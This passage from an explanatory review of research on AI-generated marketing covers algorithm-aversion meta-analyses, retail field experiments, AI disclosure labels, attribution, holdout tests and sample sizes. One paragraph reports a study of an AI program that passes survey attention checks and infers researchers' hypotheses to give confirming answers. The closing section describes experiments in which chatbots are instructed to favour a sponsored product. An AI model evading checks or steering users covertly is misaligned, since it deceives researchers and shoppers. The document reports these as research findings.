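where τ² is the variance of the true effects (0.249) and SE is the standard error of the average (0.038). Nearly all of the width comes from τ², so adding more studies would hardly narrow it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people respond better to AI than to humans in about a third of cases. Someone planning a new ad can't infer from the average of −0.21 that AI will do harm.

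Some of this variation depends on what researchers called the AI. The estimate was −0.83 for "robots", though based on only 13 effects, and between −0.17 and −0.24 for "algorithms", "assistants" and "systems". Results also depended on the human alternative, with AI doing worse than experts (−0.27) but no worse than non-experts (0.01). This fits the idea that a small shop has less to lose from using AI than a client of a good agency does.

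The effect was also twice as large in experiments where each person judged both AI and a human (−0.38) as in experiments where each person judged only one (−0.19). Seeing both may help people notice real differences, but it also makes the purpose of the study obvious.

*Not all AI is created equal* also concludes that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons support this only weakly. The effect was −0.14 when researchers measured behaviour and −0.23 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Contrary to this conclusion, the effect was larger in field studies (−0.25) than in other studies (−0.21), but only 21 of the 440 effects came from the field.

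Aversion was weaker in studies from 2020 onwards (−0.12) than in those from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42). In the later period, judgements of competence and performance showed no aversion (0.02), but feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) still showed some. People may have got used to AI, or AI may have improved. Researchers may also have begun to ask about different tasks, which could reduce measured aversion because a study of music recommendations would find less of it than a study of self-driving cars in any year.

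*Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's business school, Esade, describes 440 experiments, but the effects come from 172 studies, some of which contributed many effects. Only about a quarter of the effects come from marketing research, and many of the others concern subjects such as medicine, investing and law. The meta-analysis also includes no publications after 2023, when most companies did not yet use AI-generated images. It therefore provides a rough expectation about AI ads and a list of things to check.

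*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another large review, reached different conclusions on some of these points. It found that people were more favourable to robots than to intangible algorithms, and that their attitudes to AI were more favourable than their behaviour. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the review covers 163 studies and explains the variation by whether people think AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether they want personal treatment. Where AI lacked the advantage on these two counts, the aversion was −0.50. Both reviews found more aversion when each person judged AI and a human together, so that result looks fairly solid. The conflicting results on robots suggest that a category's average depends heavily on which studies reviewers include.

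### From intention to purchase

Exner and colleagues began their Taboola study by asking whether what consumers say about generative AI matches what they do. Intentions generally predict behaviour, but imperfectly. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. An average change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of 0.36 in behaviour. Many of those experiments dealt with health rather than shopping, so the ratio may not hold for purchases, but it suggests that a modest effect on the intention to buy may lead to a very small effect on actual buying.

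The average intention score can also change when the answers of people close to buying do not. Suppose only people who answer 7 ever buy the backpack. An ad that moves half the audience from 2 to 4 raises the average by a full point but sells no backpacks. Another ad that moves one person in fifty from 6 to 7 raises the average by only 0.02 but might double sales. Reporting the full distribution of answers, not just the average, lets readers see which of these happened.

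Ipsos reports more than 1,000 comparisons of its survey scores with sales, in which top-scoring ads had a 44% higher sales lift on average. This is better evidence than most purchase-intention scales have. But Ipsos sells the test, and it took the sales figures from marketing mix models, which estimate each ad's contribution from past sales and spending, usually without a randomly assigned group that saw no ad. Even if the score predicts sales for ordinary ads, it might be less reliable for comparing AI ads with human-made ones. If AI ads attract clicks for reasons the survey doesn't measure, the score will underrate them as a group.

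### Answers written by AI

Most of these studies recruit participants from online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments. Bui used one called Prolific. In a survey of Prolific participants for Zhang, Xu and Alvero's 2025 paper *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. The share of all answers written by AI could be lower, since people may use a model only occasionally, and clicking on a number from 1 to 7 is quicker than asking a chatbot.

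A program that completes the whole survey is a bigger threat. The political scientist Sean Westwood built one and described it in 2025 in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. It could also infer the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such programs are answering surveys in real panels.

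AI programs that complete surveys can shrink or inflate a measured effect, depending on how they answer. Suppose an AI label lowers purchase intention by 0.5 points among real people, and programs complete 20% of the surveys. If the label doesn't affect the programs' answers, the measured drop shrinks to 0.4 points. If the programs infer the hypothesis and score labelled ads a full point lower, the drop grows to 0.6, and a label with no effect on real people would still appear to lower purchase intention by 0.2 points. In a questionnaire study, programs that answer consistently would raise the correlations between scales, much as goodwill does.

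Text detectors that work well on long passages can't tell whether a rating came from a program or a person, because a 5 is the same from either. Researchers can recruit people by post or in person, or watch them answer in a laboratory, but this costs far more and still measures only what people say they would buy.

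## Experiments that measured purchases

An online shop can show AI content to a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves buy, which avoids guessing whether stated intentions would lead to sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments that largely follow this design, run between September 2023 and June 2024 on a retail platform that sells manufacturers' goods to shoppers in more than 100 countries. One of the five researchers worked for the platform, and two others were its consultants at the time.

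### Seven uses of AI at one retailer

The researchers had detailed purchase records for five of the experiments. In the table, the conversion rate is the share of everyone in a group who bought something. For the ad titles, it is the share of products that sold at least once. "Unclear" marks changes too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Sample | Clicks | Conversion rate | Sales |
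|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers | not reported | +21.7% | +16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | Plain translation of the query | 1,849,382 shoppers | +1.1% | +1.2% | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | The existing description, if any | 4,772,937 shoppers | +0.1% (unclear) | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Push messages | Messages written by staff | 13,715,528 shoppers | +3.1% | +3.0% | +1.6% (unclear) |
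| Titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1,244,016 products | −10.3% | −2.3% (unclear) | −4.5% (unclear) |

The chatbot experiment covered shoppers who asked a question before buying. The platform kept its few human agents for problems after a sale, so the comparison group got only an automatic message. The other group got a chatbot that replied in their own language at any hour. About 6% of the comparison group bought something, compared with just over 7% of the chatbot group.

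In the search experiment, shoppers typed queries in Arabic, Japanese or Polish. A model interpreted each query and passed a clearer version to the search engine. These shoppers saw a different selection of products but no AI-written text, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of AI-generated marketing content.

For the descriptions, a model wrote bullet points for about 45,000 products in five languages, and the platform placed them above the existing text. The push messages were notifications from the platform's app. Staff had written about 2,000 of them, and the model wrote nearly 2.7 million. As a precaution, the platform sent AI messages to only about 40% of the people in the AI group, so the effect on those who received one may be larger than the effect in the table.

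The last two experiments didn't measure purchases. An AI agent that wrote sellers' defences when customers disputed card payments raised the sellers' success rate by 15%. Live translation for customer service agents raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%. Both figures come from the platform's own analysts, who gave no margins of error.

### How much the baseline explains

The chatbot's 16.3% is the largest gain in sales, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 27%. But the comparison is with shoppers who got no help, and the automatic refusal they received may have put some of them off. Fang and colleagues therefore also looked at shoppers who had human agents. Compared with shoppers who got no help, those with human agents spent about 12% more, those with the chatbot 16% more, and those whose chatbot passed unsolved questions to a human 25% more.

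Shoppers with the chatbot spent 3.7% more than those with human agents, but the confidence interval runs from about 6% less to 14% more. The researchers conclude that the chatbot matched human service, though either could lead to noticeably higher spending. A chatbot would help a company that can't afford to answer questions at all much more than one that already has good staff, unless the second wants to save on wages.

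The baseline also matters for the product descriptions. Many of the products came from Chinese suppliers, who tend to rely on pictures, and nearly half had little or no written description. The AI group had more to read, so the 2.1% gain measures the effect of adding text and doesn't show that AI writes better descriptions than people do.

In the English-language part of the experiment, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words and by 0.03% for those with longer descriptions. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Conversion rates rose by 2.4% and 1.6% respectively, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). The new text probably helped products with short descriptions most, but it may have helped the others too.

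The AI-written ad titles did worse than the sellers' own. The model cut "2024 New Arrival" from the start of one seller's title for a pair of sunglasses. Fang and colleagues suspect that dropping popular phrases like this made the ads less attractive and less likely to win Google's auctions, though they say Google may also have demoted AI-written titles. Most of the lost clicks came from Google showing the ads less often. Views fell by 7.7% and clicks per view by about 3%. The model had no special training for shopping ads, so a current model, or one trained on past clicks as Meta's AdLlama was, might well do better.

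The other four uses raised sales more among inexperienced shoppers, meaning those who had spent less than the median in the previous month. The effects on bigger spenders were not statistically significant, presumably because people who know the site well need less help finding and judging products.

Fang and colleagues add up the four positive estimates to get $4.63 to $5.18 in extra sales per shopper per year. That is probably too high for an average shopper. They leave out the ad titles and assume that everyone uses the chatbot every two months, although the chatbot experiment included only people who had asked for help. They also assume that effects measured over days or weeks last all year.

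### When clicks can stand in for sales

Statisticians call an early measure that replaces the one of real interest a surrogate. Most of the live ad tests used clicks this way, but clicks are a reliable surrogate for sales only under three conditions:

1. Clicks lead to purchases.
2. The content affects sales only through clicks.
3. The extra clicks are worth as much as the usual ones, so the people behind them buy as often and spend as much.

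The push messages show how hard the last condition is to check. The table gives approximate results per 1,000 shoppers, calculated from the published estimates.

| | Staff-written messages | AI group | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 17.2 | 17.7 | +3.1% | +2.3% to +3.9% |
| Buyers | 1.61 | 1.66 | +3.0% | +0.3% to +5.6% |
| Spending per buyer | $15.62 | $15.42 | −1.3% | −7.0% to +4.4% |
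| Total sales | $25.10 | $25.50 | +1.6% | −4.8% to +8.0% |

The number of buyers rose about as much as the number of clicks, so the extra clicks seem to have led to purchases at the usual rate. But the third condition also requires normal spending, and estimated spending per buyer fell by 1.3%, enough to cancel half of the gain. The fall may be due to chance, since a few large orders can shift the average, and even 13.7 million shoppers were too few to tell. A manager who looked only at clicks would report a solid gain of 3%, although sales might have fallen by 5% or risen by 8%.

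The product descriptions violate the second condition. Shoppers saw them only after clicking on a product, so sales rose while clicks hardly changed. A test that counted only clicks would have found no effect.

The effect on a surrogate measure can also have the opposite sign from the effect on the outcome it stands for. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* (Choi, Ghose and colleagues) describes an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian platform that sells cars for about $62,000 on average. The platform randomly divided the users into seven groups of 21,000 to 23,000 each. From November 2024 to August 2025, it showed six of the groups a summary of customer reviews and showed the seventh none.

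| Summary | Label | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | none | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | none | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | "AI-Generated" | 1,768 | 87 |

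When the summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, adding the AI label raised appointments by about a fifth but cut purchases by almost half. Measuring only appointments would have made the label look beneficial. Choi and colleagues suggest that people take the whole summary more seriously because they trust an AI to have read all the reviews. They would then visit the dealer because of the strengths but be put off by the weaknesses when about to spend $62,000.

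Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, doubts that this is a general effect and points out that with so many groups, some comparisons will look striking by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop from 70 purchases to 38, because it would produce a gap that large in only about one in 1,000 comparisons, and seven groups allow just 21 pairs. Holtz's doubt about generality has more support, because the AI label made no real difference to purchases when the summary listed only strengths. Over both kinds of summary, users who saw the AI label were about 21% less likely to buy than users who saw no label, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The warning by Choi and colleagues that blanket labelling rules may backfire depends heavily on one group with 38 buyers.

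### Informing shoppers or persuading them

Fang and colleagues distinguish two ways AI content might raise sales. It can inform shoppers, for instance by telling them whether a coat is waterproof, or persuade them, by making the coat sound more appealing or the seller more professional. Better search results mostly inform, since they contain no sales talk. The chatbot, descriptions, messages and ad titles could do either.

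The researchers say that their data can't separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. More people bought, while spending per buyer stayed about the same, which fits either explanation. The larger effect on products with short descriptions suggests that information mattered, but persuasive text can also have more effect when shoppers have little else to read. The chatbot's conversations might have helped, but the platform withheld them for privacy reasons, so the researchers couldn't check whether the chatbot's answers were correct or just enthusiastic.

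An experiment could separate the effect of the facts from that of the prose by holding the facts constant. The backpack company might show some shoppers a bare list ("22 litres, 600 grams, fits a 15-inch laptop"), others the same facts in lively prose, and a third group no description. If the list sold as many bags as the prose, any increase over the third group would be due to the facts.

People may return a product if a chatbot talked them into a bad choice. Fang and colleagues followed orders for a year and found no clear rise in returns in any of the four experiments with return data. Returns fell by 3.9% with the AI descriptions and by 11.4% in the AI group for push messages. The share of four- and five-star ratings didn't clearly change, apart from a possible rise of 4.5% with the chatbot (p < 0.10).

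These results are reassuring but weaker than they seem. Only 3,076 people in the chatbot experiment bought anything, and the estimate for returns is consistent with anything from a 9% fall to a 13% rise. The 11.4% drop for push messages is suspiciously large. If it came entirely from the 40% who received AI messages, the wording of a notification must have cut their returns by more than a quarter. Returns are also measured only among buyers, and the AI messages may have attracted people who wanted different products, including some that are rarely returned.

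### Selling by live video

In livestream shopping, which is especially popular in China, a presenter shows products on video while viewers ask questions and buy. Some shops now use AI presenters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (a different Liu from the Instagram study) tested them at two shops on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site, in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*.

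*AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (UBC News, 2025) describes a study that compared a fashion retailer's sales of 328 products before and after it introduced AI presenters. Human presenters promoted 74 of the products, AI presenters promoted 72, and 182 had no presenter. Human presenters raised sales considerably, while AI presenters did barely better than no presenter. However, the retailer may have given human presenters the products whose sales it expected to rise.

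The researchers then tested improvements to a basic, cartoon-like AI presenter at an online grocer. Letting it answer questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and was the only change that made it perform as well as human presenters. A more human voice and appearance helped less. Revenue reportedly rose by 86% with live answers, which would mean that the average item sold cost about 49% more than before. Live answers alone are unlikely to explain that increase, so the 25% figure is safer to rely on.

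AI can also help viewers while a human does the selling. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, randomly gave some viewers on an Asian livestream platform an assistant that answered questions by chat. It raised purchases by 3.00% and cut return rates by 12.55% compared with the presenter alone. The researchers had submitted their paper by February 2023, so the assistant must predate today's chatbots and may not have been generative AI in the modern sense. In a separate online experiment, people found the assistant informative but distracting, and the benefit outweighed the distraction.

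The 3% gain is much smaller than the 16.3% gain from the retail chatbot, perhaps because these viewers already had a human presenter and many had no question to ask. The retail experiment covered only people who had asked a question.

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries of customer reviews raised the share of users who booked a hotel. With the summaries, users read fewer full reviews and looked at more hotels. Short, objective summaries worked best, which fits the idea that summaries inform users rather than persuade them.

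### AI-designed clothes and AI food pictures

*Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-designed and human-designed items at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, but the comparison was not randomized. A merchant can describe a dress in a few words and get realistic pictures of it on a computer-generated model. She puts her favourites on sale and has a dress made only if enough people order it. These items had a conversion rate 17.27% higher than human-designed items in the same store. Their click-through rates were 17.81% higher in search results and 13.35% higher in recommendations.

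As with the sibling ads on Taboola, both kinds came from the same seller, and the platform says it gave them equal treatment in search and recommendations. Several rival explanations remain:

- The clothes differ as well as the pictures. People may have preferred the dress itself.
- AI designs reach the shop in days instead of months, so they can follow the latest fashion.
- A computer-generated model may look better than the photographs a small shop can afford.
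- Merchants may use AI for cheaper clothes, or for types that sell easily anyway.

Lin and colleagues credit the speed and the attractive models. But eight fashion experts who didn't know which pictures were AI-generated rated those slightly lower than the real ones, 1.67 versus 1.77 out of 2. Speed or the choice of products is therefore a more likely explanation than better pictures, though experts and shoppers may have different tastes.

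Lin and colleagues' averaging method could also exaggerate the gains. They compared the two kinds of item within each store, then averaged the percentage differences across stores. If AI items sell twice as well in one store (+100%) and half as well in another (−50%), the average gain is 25%, even though neither kind is better overall. Some orders may also never become sales, because a merchant can refund the buyers of a dress that attracts too few orders. Once a dress exists, the shop could isolate the effect of the picture by showing a random half of shoppers a photograph of the dress and the other half the generated image.

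The study of food pictures in India, which was also not randomized, found the opposite. Orders on Zomato increased after it banned AI images. Dai and colleagues also found that this gain largely disappeared when they compared Zomato only with Swiggy restaurants that used the same pictures on both platforms. Those pictures had to comply with Zomato's ban, so probably few of them were AI-generated. If customers had only been reacting to news about the ban, these restaurants should have fallen behind on Swiggy too, so the result strengthens the case that the pictures themselves affected orders.

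An AI-generated picture of a dress may also be more accurate than one of a restaurant dish. Alibaba's merchants have the dress made to match the image, whereas a restaurant already has its own way of cooking the dish, and the result may look nothing like the picture.

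## Counting sales that would not have happened anyway

The retail experiments compared everything whole groups of shoppers bought. Most advertising reports instead start with a sale and identify the ads that came before it, a practice marketers call attribution.

Suppose Hannah sees the backpack ad on Instagram on Monday and a video ad on Wednesday. On Friday she types the company's name into Google, clicks the ad above the search results and buys the $60 bag. Last-click attribution credits the whole $60 to the search ad, while multi-touch attribution divides it among the three ads, perhaps at $20 each.

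Either way, the credit adds up to $60, regardless of how much the ads mattered. If Hannah had already decided to buy the bag, the ads brought in no incremental sales. If she needed the Instagram ad to hear of the bag and the search ad to find the shop, dropping either ad would have lost the company the whole $60, and no split of the $60 can show that. Last-click reports also leave out people who see an ad, never click it, and buy the bag in a shop a week later.

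These errors can favour one ad over another. The figures below are invented and leave out random variation. The company makes each ad available to 100,000 people and withholds its ads from another 100,000.

| | AI-made ad | Human-made ad | No ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases after a click | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| All purchases | 1,050 | 1,080 | 1,000 |
| Incremental sales | 50 | 80 | none |

The AI-made ad gets credit for 50% more sales but brings in fewer extra sales, because most of the people who clicked on it would have bought the bag anyway. Meta's A/B tests can mislead in the same way. As Burtch and colleagues explain, these tests count only purchases that Meta can link to an ad, while its holdout tests count every purchase in both groups. Even an A/B test with perfectly balanced audiences therefore wouldn't show which ad brings in more extra sales.

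### Search ads at eBay

eBay used to pay search engines to show its ads to people who searched for its name. Many of these people clicked and then bought something, so the ads looked very profitable. But someone who types "eBay shoes" is already looking for eBay, and a free link to the site usually appears just below the ad. When eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, nearly all of the people who would have clicked them came through the free links instead. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that these ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

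eBay also tested ads on searches that didn't mention its name, such as a search for a second-hand guitar. It switched these ads off in some of the 210 US media markets and compared sales there with sales in the rest. The ads increased purchases by new and occasional customers. But most of the money went on clicks from regular customers, who would have bought anyway, so on average the ads lost money.

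A little-known backpack company might get a better return from search ads than eBay did, since fewer people would find it without them. But if it judged an AI-written search ad by the sales that followed a click, it could repeat eBay's mistake of counting sales that would have happened anyway.

### Whom to compare in a holdout test

A holdout test measures incremental sales, but researchers still have to decide whose purchases to count, because many people eligible to see an ad never see it.

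*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) analysed 15 holdout tests on Facebook from 2015. In one of them, a retailer ran ads for two weeks. Facebook made 70% of 25.5 million people eligible to see the ads and held out the other 30%. The table gives the number of online buyers per million people. The paper multiplies all the rates by a secret number to protect the advertisers, so only the ratios between them are accurate.

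| Group | Buyers per million |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the holdout group | 330 |
| Everyone eligible to see the ads | 450 |
| Eligible people who saw them (37%) | 790 |
| Eligible people who didn't (63%) | 250 |

In the last two rows, the purchase rate was 216% higher among people who saw the ads than among those who did not. (The paper reports the increase as 316%, but that is the viewers' rate as a percentage of the non-viewers' rate.) The ads may not have caused all of that difference, because the two groups differed in other ways. People who spend a lot of time online see more ads and also buy more online, and Facebook's auctions favour showing ads to likely buyers.

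Comparing the viewers with the whole holdout group would also be wrong, because that group includes people who would never have seen the ads. The fair comparison is between everyone eligible to see the ads and everyone held out, because people were assigned to the two groups at random. This comparison gives 120 extra buyers per million.

The ads couldn't affect people who didn't see them, so all the extra buyers must be among the 37% who did. Dividing 120 by 0.37 gives about 330 extra buyers per million viewers, allowing for rounding. Without the ads, about 460 per million of these viewers would have bought something, nearly twice the rate among non-viewers. The ads therefore increased the number of buyers among viewers by an estimated 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 103%.

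### Ghost ads

Comparing everyone eligible to see an ad is fair, but the result is less precise because the purchases of people who would never have seen the ad vary by chance. For the same precision, a test that compares everyone needs about 2.7 times as many people as one that compares only the would-be viewers in both groups if 37% of people see the ad, and about 33 times as many if 3% do.

Researchers used to identify the people in the holdout group who would have seen an ad by showing that group a charity ad instead. The advertiser or the platform had to pay for the charity ads, and the comparison was unfair because of divergent delivery, in which the platform shows the two ads to different kinds of people. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) gives the example of a luxury shoe brand that uses an ad for sea turtle rescue as its control. The people who see the shoe ad would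 buy more of the shoes than the people who see the turtle ad, even without any advertising.

With ghost ads, the platform instead records when it would have shown the ad to someone in the holdout group. On Google's display network, a website can still reject an ad after Google has chosen it, so Johnson and his co-authors developed a version based on predictions:

1. When there is room for an ad, the platform runs a simulated auction that includes the advertiser's ad. It does this for people in both groups.
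2. If the ad wins, the platform records the person as a predicted viewer. Nothing appears on the screen yet.
3. The platform runs the real auction, leaving the ad out if the person is in the holdout group.
4. Researchers compare the purchases of predicted viewers in the two groups, then adjust for any who were due to see the ad but didn't.

The comparison in the fourth step has to use predicted viewers on both sides. If the simulation predicts 10% too many viewers, comparing actual viewers with predicted ones might mean comparing 1,000 people with 1,100, and the extra 100 may be a different kind of shopper.

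Johnson and colleagues tried this with an online sports and outdoors retailer that showed ads to people who had already looked at its products. These people might well have come back anyway, but the ads raised website visits by 17% and purchases by 11%.

Meta compares everyone for whom the ad entered at least one auction, whether or not it won. In the typical large test on Facebook, 77% of these people saw the ad, so Meta loses little precision by including the rest.

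### How far other methods miss

A company can lose sales by withholding ads from a holdout group, and some platforms don't offer holdout tests. Most firms don't or can't use experiments to measure the effects of their ads, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). Many instead compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, and use statistics to adjust for differences between them.

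Researchers can easily check whether such adjustments work when a holdout test has already measured the effect. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough*, did this for 663 Facebook experiments from 2019 and 2020. They set aside the holdout groups and tried to recover the results from the remaining people, using more than 5,000 facts about each user and each campaign. One method matched viewers with non-viewers who had been about as likely to see the ad. The other was double machine learning, which Liu and colleagues adapted for Instagram photos. The table shows the median increase estimated with each method.

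| What people did | Holdout test | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, mostly purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who trusted the better method would think a typical campaign was almost five times as effective as it was. Dividing every estimate by five wouldn't help, because the size of the error varies so much. In two of the 15 earlier tests, the ads raised purchases by 2.4%. For one, the closest estimate was a rise of 1,306%. For the other, most methods gave estimates showing a decrease.

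Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer blame the data more than the methods. To correct for how Facebook chooses who sees an ad, an analyst would need a record of every auction, including those the ad lost, and platforms don't normally keep one. The researchers had better data than any advertiser has, so a company that compares viewers of its AI-made ads with non-viewers is unlikely to get more accurate results. The methods were somewhat more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who already knew the company.

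A more promising approach is to learn from past experiments. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon and Moakler (2023, since revised) trained a model on campaigns that had holdout tests. The model learns how a campaign's ordinary statistics, including its last-click sales, relate to its incremental results, and can then predict those results for campaigns without a holdout group. Last-click sales help to predict an ad's effect even though they are a poor measure of it.

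In data from 2,226 Meta experiments, the model's predictions explained 88% of the variation in incremental results per dollar among campaigns it hadn't seen. Seven-day last-click attribution, the industry standard, explained 19%. This improvement depends on new campaigns resembling the old ones. If AI-made ads attract more clicks from people who would have bought anyway, a model trained on human-made ads would overestimate the ads' effect. Meta would have to keep running holdout tests on AI-made ads to find out whether this happens.

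### How many people a test needs

The size of a test depends on how much people's spending varies and how small a difference the test has to detect. A common rule is

*n* = 16 × variance ÷ difference²,

where *n* is the number of people in each of two equal groups. With this many people, a real difference of the chosen size has an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. Significance requires a measured difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The squared standard error of the difference is 2 × variance ÷ *n*, so *n* has to be 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times the variance divided by the squared difference.

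Spending varies a lot because most people buy nothing. If 1% of people buy the $60 backpack, average spending is 60 cents per person, but the standard deviation is about $6, ten times the average. The table shows the numbers needed in that case.

| Effect on average spending | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% (6 cents) | 160,000 |
| 5% (3 cents) | 640,000 |
| 2% (1.2 cents) | 4 million |
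| 1% (0.6 cents) | 16 million |

An experiment needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Real effects are often small. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports a median rise of 8% in purchases and other actions that advertisers wanted, across 432 experiments on Google's display network.

The economists Lewis and Rao studied 25 ad experiments at Yahoo and concluded that an informative test of whether an ad pays for itself may need more than ten million person-weeks, where a person-week is one person's purchases over one week. This is often harder to establish than whether the ad has any effect. Suppose the backpack ad costs one cent per person and the company keeps half of each sale as profit. The ad breaks even if it raises average spending by 2 cents, and it earns a 50% return if it raises spending by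 3 cents. To tell these two results apart, the company has to detect a one-cent difference in average spending, which takes 5.8 million people in each group.

Advertisers make an ad's effect harder to detect by keeping the holdout group small. The typical experiment in *Close Enough* held out only 10% of people. A test split this way needs about 2.8 times as many people in total as one with two equal groups for the same precision. In about a quarter of those experiments, a 10% rise had less than a 50% chance of being statistically significant, although all of them had at least a million people in the group eligible for the ad.

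### Why two ads are harder to compare than one ad with none

If the human-made backpack ad raises spending by 4% and the AI-made ad raises it by 5%, a test of the AI-made ad against no ad needs 640,000 people in each group. A test of one ad against the other has to detect a 1% difference, which takes 16 million people in each group, or 25 times as many.

The same arithmetic applies to the live tests of AI images. Lee and colleagues found that AI-made cosmetics ads got up to 19% more clicks than experts' ads. Suppose this also meant 19% more incremental sales, and that the experts' ads raised spending by 5%. The AI-made ads would then raise it by 5.95%, and confirming the difference would take about 18 million people in each group. The whole test had 105,999 impressions, which is enough to detect a large difference in clicks but far too few to detect one in incremental sales.

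Giving each ad its own holdout group makes the comparison less precise, because the difference between two lifts contains the random error of four groups instead of two. If people are randomly assigned to be eligible for one ad or the other, the company can instead compare the total purchases of everyone eligible for each. This shows which campaign sells more on that platform, though divergent delivery can still affect the result.

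### Sales taken from rivals

A sale can be incremental for one company without adding to the market's total sales. When a platform withholds a backpack ad from someone in the holdout group, the next advertiser gets the space, and that may be a rival backpack maker. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson et al.) describes this as the defensive role of advertising, because an ad can bring in a customer or stop a competitor from taking one. A holdout test rightly counts both sales for the company, but the sale kept from a competitor would have happened anyway at another shop.

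Suppose two companies sell similar backpacks in a town where 1,000 people will buy one this year whatever the ads look like. AI-made ads are better than the old ads at attracting these buyers.

| Who uses AI-made ads | Company's sales | Rival's sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Only the company | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Only the rival | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Both | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

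If the company tries AI-made ads first, it correctly finds that they raise its sales by 20%. The rival, now selling 400 bags, also correctly finds that AI-made ads would raise its sales by 25%, to 500. Once both use them, each sells as many bags as before. Either company would lose 100 sales by going back to its old ads, and adding up their two results would give 200 extra sales even though total sales had not changed. The companies may still save money if AI-made ads are cheaper to produce.

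Real markets probably fall somewhere between this example and one where every extra sale is new. A good ad may persuade someone to buy a new bag when she had planned to keep her old one for another year. The retail experiments partly allowed for switching by counting each shopper's spending with all the sellers on the platform. However, a purchase there could still replace one off the platform.

To measure the effect on a whole market, an experiment would have to randomise markets instead of shoppers. A large platform could allow AI-made ads from every backpack seller in a random half of the 210 US media markets, and only human-made ads in the rest. Researchers would compare total backpack sales in the two groups of markets, including sales by shops that don't advertise on the platform. They would need to keep counting for some months afterwards, in case the ads only led people to buy sooner.

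Such a test could also vary how many sellers use AI-made ads, with none using them in some markets, a random half in others, and all in the rest. Comparing sellers with and without AI-made ads in the half-and-half markets would show how much a seller gains over its rivals by using them. Comparing total sales across the three kinds of market would show how much of that gain comes from new sales rather than sales taken from rivals.

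The sample-size rule applies here too, with markets in place of people. Suppose total backpack sales in a media market typically differ by 5% from what researchers would expect. An experiment with 105 markets in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2% in total sales. It could easily miss a smaller change, and adding shoppers within the same 210 markets would help only to the extent that it made each market's total more predictable.

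## Product recommendations in conversations with AI assistants

A chatbot's product recommendation varies with what the shopper tells it, whereas everyone who sees a given ad sees the same picture and words. If a shopper looking for a backpack mentions flying with budget airlines, the reply will be about cabin bag size limits. If another complains that their last bag fell apart, it will be about stitching.

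A researcher can still control the instruction the model receives before the conversation. She might tell the model to help all shoppers choose a bag, but to favour the company's own bag with a random half of them. The difference between what the two halves buy is the effect of the instruction to favour that bag, including the effect of everything the model wrote because of it.

When researchers test an instruction given to a model, the model writes new text in every conversation, so the result can't depend on one unusually persuasive sentence, as it can when they test a single pair of ads. But the wording also depends on the shopper. Suppose the model mentions stitching mainly to people whose bags have broken, and these people need a new bag anyway. Chats that mention stitching will then lead to more sales even if mentioning it persuades nobody. The result also applies only to the model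 tested, since another model may carry out the same instruction differently.

### Choosing a book with a sponsored adviser

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared instructions in this way. In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

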